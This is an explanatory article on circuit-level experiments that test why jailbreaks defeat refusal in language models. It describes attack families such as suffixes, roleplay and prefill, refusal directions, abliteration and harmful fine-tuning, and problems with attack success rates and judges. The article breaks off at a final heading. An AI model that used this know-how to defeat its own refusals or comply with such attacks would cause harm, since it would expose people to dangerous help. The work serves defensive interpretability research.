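# Testing Explanations of Language Model Jailbreaks with Circuit-Level Experiments

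## Jailbreaks, refusal and the inside of a language model

A jailbreak is a prompt, or a forced start to the model's answer, that gets a safety-trained language model to comply with a request it refuses when asked plainly. Anyone can see whether a jailbreak works by reading the reply, but explaining why it works is harder because the reply is computed from billions of numerical weights that nobody set by hand. When those weights are public, researchers can record what happens inside the model, change it, and check an explanation against the result. Understanding these experiments requires some knowledge of how models learn to refuse and which parts of a model turn a request into an answer.

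A developer first trains a language model on a very large corpus to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one). *The Struggle Between Continuation and Refusal* (2026) points out that this training gives the model a tendency to continue coherently from whatever text comes before. The model learns to refuse mostly in a later stage, called fine-tuning, when the developer continues the training on smaller and more selective material. The developer may use example conversations in which the assistant helps with ordinary requests and declines dangerous ones, or may use pairs of answers and adjust the weights toward the better answer in each pair (preference optimisation). Either method can produce a model that refuses. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) worked with 13 open chat models of 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, trained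 in both ways, and the models refused nearly all of the harmful requests put to them.

Nobody writes a rule about refusing at any point in this process. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, note that people specify how a model learns but not what it learns. Researchers therefore need experiments to find out where refusal sits in the network and what triggers it. Models also differ in how often they refuse. Kwon (2026), in *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, found that three small models refused almost every plainly worded harmful request, while a fourth, SmolLM2, refused only 63%. A jailbreak can only overturn a refusal that would have happened without it, so careful studies first check how the model responds without the attack.

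Five families of attack are common. An optimised suffix is a string, usually gibberish to a human reader, that a search algorithm finds and the attacker appends to the request. Roleplay wraps the request in a persona and a scenario. Encoding disguises the request, for instance in a cipher or a language that safety training covered little. Many-example attacks fill the prompt with invented exchanges in which an assistant complies with every request. Prefill leaves the prompt unchanged and sets the opening words of the model's answer, typically to something agreeable, so that the model continues from them. This list is not complete. Kumar and Ahuja (2026), in *Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models*, mention newer attacks that spread a request over several turns or break it into parts, and these are hard to describe as a single prompt pattern.

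### One request on its way through the model

Suppose a user asks a chat model how to break into a neighbour's house. Software outside the network splits the sentence into tokens and places them in a chat template, a fixed set of extra tokens that mark the start and end of the user's turn and the start of the assistant's. The model receives a single sequence that starts with template tokens and any system text (the developer's standing instructions), followed by the request and then a few template tokens that introduce the answer.

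Those last few, the assistant-start tokens, are the same for every request. There are four of them in Llama-3.1-8B, three in Gemma-2-9B and seven in Qwen3-14B with its reasoning mode off, by the count of Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026), in *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*. For such contentless tokens they get a great deal of scrutiny. They are the last thing the model reads before it answers, and whatever settles the first word of the answer has to reach the final one of them. (Papers draw the boundary a little differently. Arditi and colleagues count every template token after the request, including the one that closes the user's turn; Chowdhury and colleagues leave that one out of their later experiments.)

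Each token starts as a vector, a list of numbers from a lookup table. The components in each layer then add to that vector, and the running total at each position is called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel. It does no processing of its own. The stream may be hundreds of numbers wide in small models and tens of thousands wide in large ones.

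Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers, and each one does two things in turn. Leaving aside details such as normalisation, and writing xᵢ for the state at the i-th token, the arithmetic is:

yᵢ = xᵢ + Attention(x₁, x₂, …, xᵢ)

new xᵢ = yᵢ + MLP(yᵢ)

Information moves between tokens only in the attention step, which consists of many attention heads running in parallel. Each head assigns a weight to every position up to the current one, mixes information from those positions in proportion to the weights, and adds the result to the stream at the current position. Elhage and colleagues stress that where a head copies from is separate from what it copies. This matters for jailbreaks because an attack might change which tokens a head attends to without changing what the head does with their information. The MLP, a feed-forward component, then transforms each token's vector separately.

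In the burglary request, attention heads at the assistant-start positions can bring forward information from the words about breaking in and the words about the neighbour's house, and later MLPs can process the combination. After the last layer, the model converts the state at the final position into logits, one score for each token in its vocabulary, and then converts the logits into probabilities. The most probable token may begin an apology or a set of instructions. The software picks a token, appends it to the sequence, and repeats the process for the next one.

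Kumar and Ahuja compare only the probabilities for the first answer token, because generating a full reply for every small change inside the network takes a lot of compute. They say this proxy takes little compute and works well in practice, but it can miss refusals because a model can begin by agreeing and decline a sentence later.

### Which states an attack can reach

Under the attention formula, the state at position i depends only on positions 1 to i, so a later token never changes an earlier state. An attack can therefore change only the states from its first token onward, and we know this before measuring anything.

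| Attack family | Where its tokens go | States it cannot change |
|---|---|---|
| Optimised suffix | After the request | Everything up to the end of the request |
| Roleplay | Usually before and after the request | Template and system text ahead of the persona |
| Encoding | In place of the plain request | Template and system text ahead of the request |
| Many examples | Before the request | Template and system text ahead of the first example |
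| Prefill | After the assistant-start tokens | The whole prompt, assistant-start tokens included |

Prefill is the extreme case. Kwon notes that the model's state at the last prompt token is bit-for-bit identical with and without the forced opening, and presents this as a structural fact, not a measurement. Reporting that a model "still recognises harm" at the request under a prefill attack is therefore uninformative, because the attack begins after the request. The same report about a roleplay prompt would be informative, because the persona comes before the request and could have changed the states there.

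Under the rule, earlier states stay the same only if the text before them is the same. In the main behavioural comparison by Chowdhury and colleagues, four roleplay wrappers reduced average refusal in four models from 41.0–99.4% to 0–10.4%. But in the Llama and Qwen models, the plain requests came with a one-sentence system message and the wrapped ones did not. Gemma's template has no place for a system message, so neither kind of request had one. In the Llama and Qwen models, the missing message could explain some of the drop in refusal and some of the change in the states that follow it. Chowdhury and colleagues acknowledge this, and they hold the system message fixed in their later experiments.

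A suffix added after the burglary request cannot change the states at the request, but it may reduce their influence. Attention heads at later positions have more tokens to attend to and may copy less from the request.

### Directions, features and circuits

A residual-stream state is a list of perhaps several thousand numbers, which can be treated as a point in a space with one axis per number. The individual numbers mean little. Elhage and colleagues point out that one could rotate the whole space, adjust the weights to match, and get exactly the same behaviour from the model. Researchers therefore look for directions in the space, which normally run along many axes at once. A state's distance along a direction is a single number that researchers can compare between prompts. The refusal direction is the one along which refused and answered requests differ on average. It is named for what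 happens when experimenters add or remove it. Arditi and colleagues say that its meaning remains unclear and that it might represent something like harm or danger.

That caution applies to every labeled direction. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, adopt three conditions from earlier philosophical work for saying that an internal state represents a property such as harmfulness. First, the state has to carry information about the property. Second, the model has to use that information, so that removing it makes the model do worse at the task. Third, the state has to be capable of being wrong. If researchers insert the pattern for "harmful" while the model processes a harmless request, the model should become more likely to treat the request as harmful. A classifier that predicts harmfulness from a state with near-perfect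 accuracy establishes only the first condition.

"Feature" is a looser word. Its uses, as *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) sorts them, include a single neuron, a direction, an element in the dictionary of a sparse autoencoder, and a node in a circuit. The sparse autoencoder needs a word of explanation. It is a small separate network that researchers train to rewrite a model's state as a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero, and then to rebuild the original state from that list:

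f = φ(Wₑx + bₑ)

x̂ = W_d f + b_d

Here x is the state, f is the long sparse list, x̂ is the reconstruction and φ is a simple nonlinear function. Each entry of f has its own direction in the residual stream, and researchers hope that each stands for one recognisable concept. They want a longer list because of the superposition hypothesis, which holds that a network packs more concepts into its state than it has neurons by letting them overlap. However, the same state can be rewritten in more than one way. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) concludes that the data do not settle which set of features is the mechanism, so an explanation in terms of autoencoder features depends partly on the autoencoder.

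A circuit is a set of components and the connections between them that carry out some behaviour. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) adds that it should be the minimal such set. Claiming to have found a circuit is therefore a much stronger claim than saying that certain heads matter. In Llama-3.1-8B, Chowdhury and colleagues found that replacing the outputs of a few heads and an MLP with those from a prompt lacking one of the roleplay components sharply reduced harmful answers. They then looked for dependence between these parts and later ones, but could not distinguish it from the effect of control components. They therefore claim only that the parts they found influence harmful answers, not that they form a circuit.

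### What makes an explanation mechanistic

An explanation of a jailbreak is mechanistic if it identifies internal states or components and describes how the attack changes them and how that change produces compliance. Ayonrinde and Jaburi give a general definition with four conditions. The explanation must concern the network itself ("model-level"), so an account of how a prompt got past a separate filter in front of a chatbot does not count. It must refer to things that exist in the network ("ontic"). It must trace a chain of causes step by step ("causal-mechanistic"), without the gaps that a correlation, a general law or a statement of purpose would leave. It must also be falsifiable, which according to their companion paper, *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), means that it yields testable predictions.

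They also distinguish two ways an explanation can fit a model. It may give the same outputs, or its intermediate steps may match the model's own. For example, the rule "the model refuses when a request contains alarming words" might predict most refusals on a list of test prompts even if no part of the network works that way.

One popular account of roleplay attacks, that the persona gets the model to slip into a character who has no rules, can't yet be tested by experiment. It may well be partly right, but the only evidence offered that the model has slipped into character is that it answered, which is the behavior the account is meant to explain. The account doesn't specify a state that differs between a model in character and one out of it, so an experimenter has nothing to change. Researchers could turn it into a mechanistic explanation by finding such a state and showing that refusal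 returns when they restore its usual value.

Arditi and colleagues' account of suffix attacks has the right form. They took one small model, Qwen 1.8B Chat, one optimised suffix and 128 harmful requests that the model normally refuses. They ran each request alone, with the optimised suffix, and with a random suffix of the same length. At the last token before the answer, the model's internal state pointed strongly along the refusal direction for the requests alone and for those with a random suffix. With the optimised suffix, this refusal signal fell to about the level seen for harmless requests. The residual stream is a sum of contributions from the model's components, so they could measure which components produced the signal. They examined the eight attention heads that contributed most. These heads normally copy information from the request, but with the optimised suffix their attention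 shifted from the request to the suffix, and they contributed less to the refusal direction. Arditi and colleagues therefore propose that the suffix draws these heads' attention away from the request, which weakens the refusal signal and leads the model to answer.

The evidence for the last link is fairly strong, since elsewhere in the same paper removing the refusal direction made models comply and adding it made them refuse harmless requests. The evidence for the earlier links is observational. The random suffix rules out the possibility that any extra text would have the same effect, but no run in the analysis forced the heads to attend to the request again to see whether refusal would return. The analysis also covers one model and one suffix, as the paper notes.

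Yin, Han and Li (2026), in *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks*, also trace the damage to particular heads in the early layers, which the tokens of the attack template suppress. When they suppressed a few of those heads directly, with no attack in the prompt, the model behaved as if jailbroken on requests it normally refuses. Heads in the middle layers stayed active even when attacks succeeded, so one part of the network can carry a weakened signal while another carries an intact one.

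## What attack success rates show and which explanations they leave open

Most of what we know about jailbreaks comes from counting them. A researcher takes a set of harmful requests, applies an attack to each, lets the target model generate an answer, and has a judge (a person or, far more often, a program) decide whether the answer does what the request asked for. The attack success rate is the share of requests for which the judge decides yes. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, give a notation for these parts, and with one answer per request the rate is:

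ASR = (1/n) Σ J(L(τ(Pᵢ)); Pᵢ)

Here Pᵢ is the i-th request in its plain form, τ is the attack's rewriting of it, L is the target model, and J is the judge, which returns 1 or 0 after comparing the answer with the plain request. No term in the formula describes the model's internals. Each part can also introduce errors, some of which matter more for testing explanations than for ranking attacks.

### How the number goes wrong

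Some of the requests used to test jailbreaks aren't harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues reviewed 160 requests from a large comparison of jailbreaks by Chu and colleagues, in which models gave answers scored as successful to 31–52% of the requests without any attack. Several ask for things like tips on using adult dating apps. Of the ten requests about political activities, Chouldechova and colleagues found one whose answer would clearly break OpenAI's policy, seven that were borderline and two that were clearly acceptable. A model that answers a harmless request hasn't been jailbroken, so an experimenter who looks inside it won't find a defeated refusal to explain.

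Researchers also count repeated attempts differently. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) lists three conventions: averaging over N attempts at each request, counting a request as broken if any of N attempts succeeds, and counting it as broken if any of several variants of the attack succeeds. If a model answers a request once in a hundred tries, the average is 1%, but the chance of at least one success in 392 tries is 98% (1 − 0.99³⁹²). Chouldechova and colleagues chose 392 because one published comparison had drawn 392 answers per request for a new attack, which scored 89%, but only one per request for an older suffix attack, which scored 31%. They also sent Chu and colleagues' 160 plain requests to Llama 2 7B Chat 50 times each, with very random sampling. The judge flagged at least one answer for 83% of the requests. The best of the 17 jailbreaks in Chu and colleagues' comparison had scored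 88% on that model, with a slightly different judge.

An any-of-50 rate, which counts an attack as successful if the model complies in at least one of 50 runs, is hard to explain mechanistically. If the prompt is the same in all 50 runs, so is every internal state up to the end of the prompt. Those states can't explain why the model complied in one run but not in the other 49, because the difference arose while the answer was being sampled.

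The success rate also depends on the judge, the method used to decide whether an attack succeeded. The simplest judge is a list of refusal phrases, and an attack counts as a success if the answer doesn't open with one of them. *Did the LLM Answer the Question?* (Davis, Emil-Popescu and Jana, 2026) describes a model that was asked for an advertisement persuading children to eat laundry detergent and instead warned parents to keep the packets away from them. The phrase list scored this as a jailbreak because the warning didn't start with a stock apology. Newer studies ask another language model whether the answer complies, sometimes with a scoring rubric, or train a classifier to decide.

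An attack's measured success rate can depend heavily on which model judges the responses. Davis and colleagues ran a suffix attack against Qwen2-7B-Instruct with three different judging models, keeping the wording of the judging question fixed, and got success rates of 6%, 10% and 88%. The judging model also took part in the attack, so each figure comes from a separate run, and the differences may not come from judging alone.

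Answers that neither refuse nor help cause many of the scoring errors. When Davis and colleagues sorted human-labelled answers by type, the phrase list scored every incoherent answer as a jailbreak. Language models that judged the answers with a plain yes/no question got all the incoherent ones right, but on average they missed about 58% of the incomplete harmful answers and 62% of the substantive ones. Incoherence is especially important in this field because experimenters who change a model's internal states often damage its language as well, and a phrase list scores a model that produces gibberish the same as one that has stopped refusing.

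*An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six of the better judges on the same human labels. The best, JADES, breaks a request into weighted sub-questions and scores the answer on each. It agreed with the human labels on 92.3% of the answers in one dataset and 95.2% in another. The judge from JailbreakBench, a widely used benchmark, reached 85.5% on the second dataset. That dataset excludes refusals, and only 73 of its 330 answers were jailbreaks, so a judge that marked every answer as a failed attack would have agreed with 78% of the labels. More than a third of the answers that the JailbreakBench judge flagged were not jailbreaks (its precision was 64.7%).

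*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports much worse results from an audit with 6,642 human labels. A classifier from the HarmBench benchmark agreed with people on 88.3% of the answers in Mu's first dataset, but its agreement fell as low as 45% on the audit's balanced sample, for answers that Llama-3.1-8B gave to plain requests. The choice of answers helps explain the difference. People in the audit labelled only answers that another judge, StrongREJECT, had already flagged as harmful, which excluded most ordinary refusals and left the cases that are hard to judge. (By the paper's counts, people rated 1,437 of these flagged answers harmful, or about 22%. The paper prints 78%, apparently with the two percentages swapped.) On a more ordinary mixture of answers, *Just Ask Jev* (Guo, Deng and colleagues, 2026) found that StrongREJECT's scorer agreed well with human labels, with a kappa of 0.811,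 where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

So "no better than a coin flip" describes judges only on the difficult cases that remain. Those cases still matter a lot because they include all of StrongREJECT's false positives, and an attack that makes thousands of attempts has thousands of chances to produce one. In one comparison in the audit, such an attack had the highest success rate as usually reported and the lowest after correcting for the judge's precision.

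Chouldechova and colleagues write down what judge errors do to a one-attempt success rate. If α is the true rate, TPR the share of real successes that the judge catches and FPR the share of failures that it wrongly flags, then the expected measured rate is:

E[ASR] = TPR · α + FPR · (1 − α)

Suppose two models actually comply half the time, and the judge is 80% accurate on both. If the judge catches 90% of successes and wrongly flags 30% of failures on the first model, the measured success rate is 60%. If it catches 76% of successes and wrongly flags 16% of failures on the second, the measured rate is 46%. The 14-point gap comes entirely from the judge. An internal intervention can create the same kind of gap between a model's measured rates before and after it, if it changes the style of the model's answers.

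Researchers also have to decide whether an attack succeeds when the model complies but gives a useless answer. The labellers in the coin-flip audit counted malicious code that wouldn't run as harmful, because the model had tried to comply. StrongREJECT's rubric gives higher scores to specific and convincing answers. Compliance seems the better criterion for testing explanations of refusal, because a theory of why the model failed to refuse doesn't have to explain whether its answer was correct.

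### Two failure modes of safety training

The standard behavioural account of why jailbreaks work comes from *Jailbroken* (2023), in which Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt proposed two ways for safety training to fail. They called one of them competing objectives. Developers train a model toward several goals, such as following instructions and avoiding harm, and an attack can set these against each other. Their example is a request that also tells the model to begin its answer with an agreeable phrase. The instruction looks harmless, and training penalises models for refusing harmless instructions, so the model follows it. (In a prefill attack the attacker, not the model, writes those words.)

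The other failure is mismatched generalisation, where the model has capabilities in a domain that its safety training doesn't extend to. For example, a model may have learned to read a cipher from the huge pretraining corpus, while the far smaller set of safety examples contained only requests in plain language.

*A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still calls this account a prominent hypothesis and tries to refine it, while noting that the specific reasons why safeguards fail under particular attacks remain poorly understood. Wei and colleagues trace both failures to data and training, which explains why a weakness exists but not what a given prompt changes inside the network. "Competing objectives" is also hard to refute by measuring how often attacks succeed, because any success can be explained by saying that helpfulness outweighed safety.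 That explanation leaves open whether the refusal signal got weaker or something else got stronger.

### Three causal theories

According to the suppression theory, a jailbreak works by weakening the internal signal that produces refusal. According to the disconnection theory, the model still represents the request as harmful, but this no longer leads to refusal. According to the continuation theory, the model's tendency to continue the text or follow its format outweighs a refusal signal that may be fully intact.

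These explanations are causal, so each implies how the model would have behaved under different conditions. If the suppression explanation is right, the model would have refused if its refusal signal had stayed as strong as it is for the plain request. Experimenters can try to restore that signal with activation patching (replacing an internal state with one recorded in another run) or steering (adding a direction to an internal state). They can measure the effect with the logit difference, which is the model's score for a refusing next token minus its score for a complying one.

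| Theory | Predicted measurement under a successful attack | Predicted effect of an intervention | Result that would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suppression | The refusal signal is well below its plain-request level | Restoring the signal to that level brings refusal back, and a matched random change does not | The attack succeeds with the refusal signal intact, or restoring the signal leaves the model compliant |
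| Disconnection | The harm signal stays near its plain-request level, while the refusal signal or its effect on the answer falls | Repairing the link from harm to refusal brings refusal back, and strengthening the harm signal alone does little | The harm signal collapses too, and restoring it alone brings refusal back |
| Continuation | Harm and refusal signals stay near their plain-request levels, and components that favour complying tokens contribute more | Removing the extra pull brings refusal back without raising the refusal signal | Removing the extra pull changes nothing, or refusal returns only when the refusal signal rises |

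Each refutation applies to one attack on one model. A theory could fail for prefill and hold for suffixes.

A toy model shows why the success rate can't distinguish between the three explanations. Each request has a harm reading, h. On a plain request, the refusal signal, r, equals h, and the pull toward answering, c, equals 1. The model refuses whenever r is greater than c, so it refuses all of 100 plain requests with h spread evenly between 2 and 12. One attack lowers h by 7, and r falls with it. A second leaves h alone but lets only an eighth of it through to r. A third leaves both alone and raises c to 8. Under each attack, the model answers the same 60 requests, those whose original h was below 8, so even a list of which requests got through wouldn't distinguish between the explanations.

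Resetting a single quantity to the value it has for a plain request distinguishes the attacks. The table shows how many requests the model still answers after each reset.

| What the attack does | No reset | Reset h, and let r follow | Reset r | Reset c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakens the signal at its source (suppression) | 60 | 0 | 0 | 60 |
| Blocks the link from harm to refusal (disconnection) | 60 | 60 | 0 | 60 |
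| Raises the pull to answer (continuation) | 60 | 60 | 60 | 0 |

A test for suppression has to reset the refusal signal r to the value it had without the attack, and no higher. Adding 7 to r under the continuation attack makes the model refuse all 100 requests, even though that attack never weakened r. Restoring refusal with a strong enough push along the refusal direction is therefore poor evidence for suppression.

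Real attacks may not fit a single theory as neatly as the toy ones do. Arditi and colleagues' suffix lowered the refusal signal, which is suppression, but it left in place whatever the model had registered at the request, which seems to fit disconnection. Both theories fit any attack that lowers the refusal signal but not the harm signal. Mismatched generalisation raises a different possibility, that the model never registers the harm of an encoded request. The refusal signal would then be low for lack of input, and the disconnection theory would be false for that attack.

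### The same compliance from different internal changes

The argument so far is about what could happen, and *Behind Harmful Compliance* (Kabir and Tiganj, 2026) provides a case where it does. Kabir and Tiganj made Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct compliant in three ways, then examined the effects of each. They changed the models' weights instead of using jailbreak prompts, and then asked the altered models for harmful things directly.

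Supervised fine-tuning trained the model to imitate harmful answers. Reinforcement learning had the model write its own answers, and a judge model rewarded those that broke a safety policy. Abliteration edited the model to stop selected components from writing along the refusal direction. All three methods produced harmfulness scores near the maximum of 5 on two standard sets of harmful requests. From these scores alone, the methods appear to have done the same thing to the model.

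Kabir and Tiganj then tried to repair the models. They took an altered model's internal state h for a harmful request and moved it along the original model's refusal direction v, toward the value that the original model has for the same request:

h′ = h + λ(a₀ − a)v

In this formula, a is the altered model's projection on v and a₀ is the original model's. Setting λ = 1 returns the projection exactly to its original value. In both model families, the repair worked strongly on the abliterated models, partly on the reinforcement-learning models and hardly at all on the fine-tuned ones. Random directions served as controls. The sizes of these effects appear only in a chart and are the best results over a range of layers and strengths, including strengths above 1. Those higher strengths push the projection past its original value, which, as in the toy model, can produce refusals for reasons unrelated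 to the original fault.

The success with abliteration is not very surprising, since the experimenters restored what the edit had removed. The reinforcement-learning models are more interesting because they complied with harmful requests even though they kept much of the original separation between harmful and harmless requests along the refusal direction. When given multiple-choice questions about whether a request broke policy and whether a safe assistant should refuse it, they answered much as the original models did, while the fine-tuned models did badly. In the reinforcement-learning models, then, recognising harm seems to have become disconnected from refusing. But the questions came in a separate prompt, so the answers show that these models can identify harmful requests when asked, not necessarily that they do so while complying.

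Kabir and Tiganj also tested adding an instruction to consider safety before answering. Harmfulness fell from 5.0 to 1.0 in the reinforcement-learning version of Qwen, but only from 4.8 to 4.1 in the fine-tuned version. They conclude that fine-tuned models are nearly insensitive to the instruction, but their Llama results don't support this. Harmfulness fell from 4.9 to 2.5 in the fine-tuned version of Llama, slightly more than the drop from 5.0 to 2.7 in the reinforcement-learning version.

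The models also behaved differently on tests that went beyond direct harmfulness. On requests pooled from two other benchmarks, the fine-tuned Llama complied with 46%, the abliterated version with 78% and the reinforcement-learning version with 81%. The fine-tuned version's score on a set of school mathematics problems fell from 76.9 to 2.4, while the other two stayed at about 77. Unlike the others, the reinforcement-learning models produced false claims of having done things they had no means of doing, and they made up information 97–99% of the time in a test with questions about nonexistent things. Further training reduced this rate to 2% in Llama and 79% in Qwen, but most of the harmful compliance remained.

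A broad enough set of behavioural tests can tell some of these models apart, but it can't locate the fault. The comparison between methods also has weaknesses, which Kabir and Tiganj acknowledge. They trained each version once, with different learning rates, and had to push fine-tuning further to match the compliance of reinforcement learning, which may account for some of the damage. It is also unclear why the repair failed on the fine-tuned models. Their refusal mechanism may be broken in many places, or the original direction may no longer play the same role in the new weights.

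The study suggests that models with the same harmfulness score can need different repairs. It does not settle which theory is right for a roleplay prompt or a suffix, since a prompt changes the model's activations but not its weights.

### What counting answers does better

Behavioural tests examine the text that reaches the user, which is what people care about. A full answer also includes any refusal that comes too late for a first-token measurement to detect. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that red teaming (deliberately attacking a system to find its faults) can serve as an existence proof. One clearly harmful answer establishes that a vulnerability exists, whatever the success rate and whether anyone can explain it.

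Behavioural tests also use larger samples than internal analyses. *A Coin Flip for Safety* covers five attack methods and four models, and allows up to 10,000 attempts per request for one of the attacks. An internal analysis of one suffix on one small model, like Arditi and colleagues', can show how the attack works in that setting, but measuring how often it works elsewhere requires broad behavioural testing.

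Finally, counting answers requires only sending prompts and reading replies, so it works on closed models, whose weights outsiders can't inspect or edit. But the coin-flip audit left out proprietary models because providers change or withdraw them without notice, and because sending harmful material for judgement frequently got accounts suspended.

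## Logit differences: measuring the choice between refusing and complying

Generating full answers takes time, and judges often misread the difficult ones. Most experiments inside a model therefore use a quicker measure, taken at the last assistant-start token, just before the model writes anything. At that point the model has a logit for every token in its vocabulary. The experimenter picks one token that usually opens a refusal and one that usually opens a compliant answer, and subtracts one logit from the other:

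LD = z(refuse) − z(comply)

A positive logit difference means that the model favours refusing. The size has a direct meaning too. A token's probability is e^z divided by a sum over the whole vocabulary, and that sum is the same for both tokens, so it cancels:

p(refuse) / p(comply) = e^LD

Here are invented scores for the burglary request, with and without an attack:

| Prompt | Refusing token | Complying token | Logit difference | Odds |
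|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 14.2 | 11.0 | +3.2 | About 25 to 1 for refusal |
| Attacked request | 9.5 | 13.1 | −3.6 | About 37 to 1 for compliance |

The attack moved the logit difference by 6.8, which multiplies the odds of compliance by about 900.

A logit difference shows that the balance tipped toward complying, but it can't distinguish the suppression theory from the continuation theory. Reading the two scores separately doesn't settle the question either, because adding the same number to every logit leaves every probability unchanged. Here the refusing token lost 4.7 and the complying token gained only 2.1, so the attack seems mainly to have weakened refusal. But if we add 4.7 to every logit after the attack, the two scores become 14.2 and 17.8, which puts the whole change on the complying side without altering any probability.

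### One pair, a set of tokens, or the whole distribution

Comparing a single pair of tokens is unreliable if the model can refuse in more than one way. Suppose the refusing token in the table is "I", as in "I cannot", and a patch lowers its score on the plain request from 14.2 to 10.0 while raising "As", as in "As an AI", to 14.0. The logit difference falls from +3.2 to −1.0, although the model is still about to refuse.

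Arditi and colleagues avoid this by adding up the probabilities of a set R of refusal tokens and taking the log-odds of the total:

P = Σ p(t) for t in R

refusal score = log( P / (1 − P) )

If the set contains both "I" and "As", and no other token besides the complying one has significant probability, the score in the example drops only slightly, from +3.2 to +3.0. Arditi and colleagues used two tokens for Qwen's chat models, the first tokens of "I'm sorry" and "As an AI", and needed only one for each of the other four model families. They also used the score to filter their data, dropping harmful requests that scored below zero and harmless ones that scored above zero.

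The third common measure compares the model's whole next-token distribution in two runs. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of q from p is:

KL(p‖q) = Σ p(t) · log( p(t) / q(t) ), summed over the whole vocabulary

It is zero when the distributions are identical and grows as q gives less probability to the tokens that p favours. It is about 3.3 between the plain and attacked runs in the table, counting only the two tokens. Kumar and Ahuja use it because it doesn't require choosing refusal tokens in advance. They search for small internal changes that restore a jailbroken model's prediction to the one it makes for the plain request.

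KL divergence measures how far a prediction has moved, but not in which direction. If an intervention moves the prediction far from the attacked run's, the model may have returned to refusing, or it may be about to write gibberish. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha, 2026) addresses this by measuring the distance to both reference runs and subtracting one from the other, so that a change counts only if it brings the prediction closer to one run than to the other.

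The best measure depends on the question. The logit difference between a single pair of tokens suits a model with one dominant opening for refusals and one for compliant answers, and it is the easiest measure to split among components. A set of tokens is safer when refusals open in several ways. KL divergence is good for detecting side effects. Arditi and colleagues used the log-odds score to find directions that control refusal, then used KL divergence on harmless requests to reject those whose removal disturbed the model's other predictions. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) recommends computing several measures and trusting the logit difference most when they disagree. The choice of measure matters more in a first search for important components, where a bad measure can mislead, than in a final test of a hypothesis, where all the measures should agree.

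### What a yes-or-no label hides

Suppose an experimenter takes the attacked run and restores one attention head's output to its value for the plain request, and the logit difference rises from −3.6 to −0.5. The complying token still has the higher score, so a label of "refused" or "complied" records no effect. The share of the gap that the patch closed gives a different picture:

share restored = (LD patched − LD attacked) / (LD plain − LD attacked) = 3.1 / 6.8 ≈ 46%

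Labels can also make a small effect look large. A patch that moves the logit difference from −0.1 to +0.1 flips the label, even though the difference barely changes. But if several heads contribute to refusal, patching any one of them alone may not flip the label, and an experimenter who counts flips would conclude that none of them matters.

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) explicitly uses the fractional drop in logit difference as its main measure and the share of flipped predictions as a secondary one. Its task is simpler, in that a model completes a sentence with one of two names. The correct name's logit was higher by 3.5 on average, which corresponds to odds of about 33 to 1, and a patch had to overcome that whole lead before the prediction changed.

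Probabilities are graded too, but they compress changes near 0 and 1. *Forbidden Facts* (2023) gives the example of a token whose probability rises from 99% to 99.9999%. The probability increases by less than one percentage point and its logarithm by only 0.01, but the token's logit must rise by 9.22 if the other logits stay fixed. That is larger than the shift produced by the whole attack in the table.

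The compression is a particular problem for components that work against refusal. Under the attack in the table, the refusing token has a probability of 2.7%, counting only the two tokens. A patch that raises the logit difference by 2 takes the probability to 16.8%. An equally strong patch in the other direction takes it to 0.4%, a change that is easy to miss on a chart. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) argues that probability can overlook such negative components. The paper also found that the choice of measure affects where an effect appears to be located. When GPT-2 XL recalled a fact, the last token of the fact's subject appeared much more important when measured by probability than by logit difference (a ratio of 4.33 against 1.22 with one way of corrupting the prompt).

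### Dividing the difference among heads and MLPs

The logit difference has another advantage. Because the residual stream is a sum, researchers can divide the score among the components that wrote to it. After the last layer, the model rescales the state and compares it with a fixed vector w for each token in the vocabulary. Writing o for a component's output (counting the token's starting vector as one) and s for the scale, and leaving out constant terms, we get:

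LD = Σ o · (w(refuse) − w(comply)) / s, summed over all components

Each term is one component's direct contribution. The technique is called direct logit attribution. For the plain request, it might split the +3.2 into +2.0 from heads, +1.1 from MLPs and +0.1 from the starting vector. A set's log-odds don't divide this neatly, because the logarithm of a sum isn't the sum of the logarithms. (When Arditi and colleagues looked for the heads behind the refusal signal, they did the same arithmetic with the refusal direction in place of the token vectors.)

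Such a breakdown requires only one run of the model, and the amounts it lists add up exactly to the logit difference. But removing a component may not change the logit difference by the amount listed for it.

One reason is the scale s, which depends on the whole state. Say a head contributes +1.0 of the +3.2. Removing it would leave +2.2 if s stayed the same, but if the state also shrinks and s falls by 10%, dividing by the smaller s gives about +2.4. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) tested this by removing a head and freezing every later component except the final rescaling. The rescaling alone recovered a significant part of the lost logit difference.

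A larger problem is that direct attribution counts only what a component adds directly to the final scores, and leaves out its effect through later components. For example, a head in an early layer might copy the information that a request concerns burglary to the last position, where later MLPs use it to produce a refusal. Attribution would credit most of the refusal to the MLPs and little to the head, even though the model might comply without the head. It can therefore miss where an attack first interferes with the refusal.

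Later components can also erase what earlier ones wrote. In *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023) found heads in a four-layer model that consistently remove the output of earlier heads. If one head writes +2 toward refusal and a later one removes it, the breakdown shows a strong refusal head and an equally strong compliance head, even though the second only removes the first head's output. They studied one very small model, so their result shows that this error can happen but not how common it is in chat models.

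### Whether the first token stands for the whole answer

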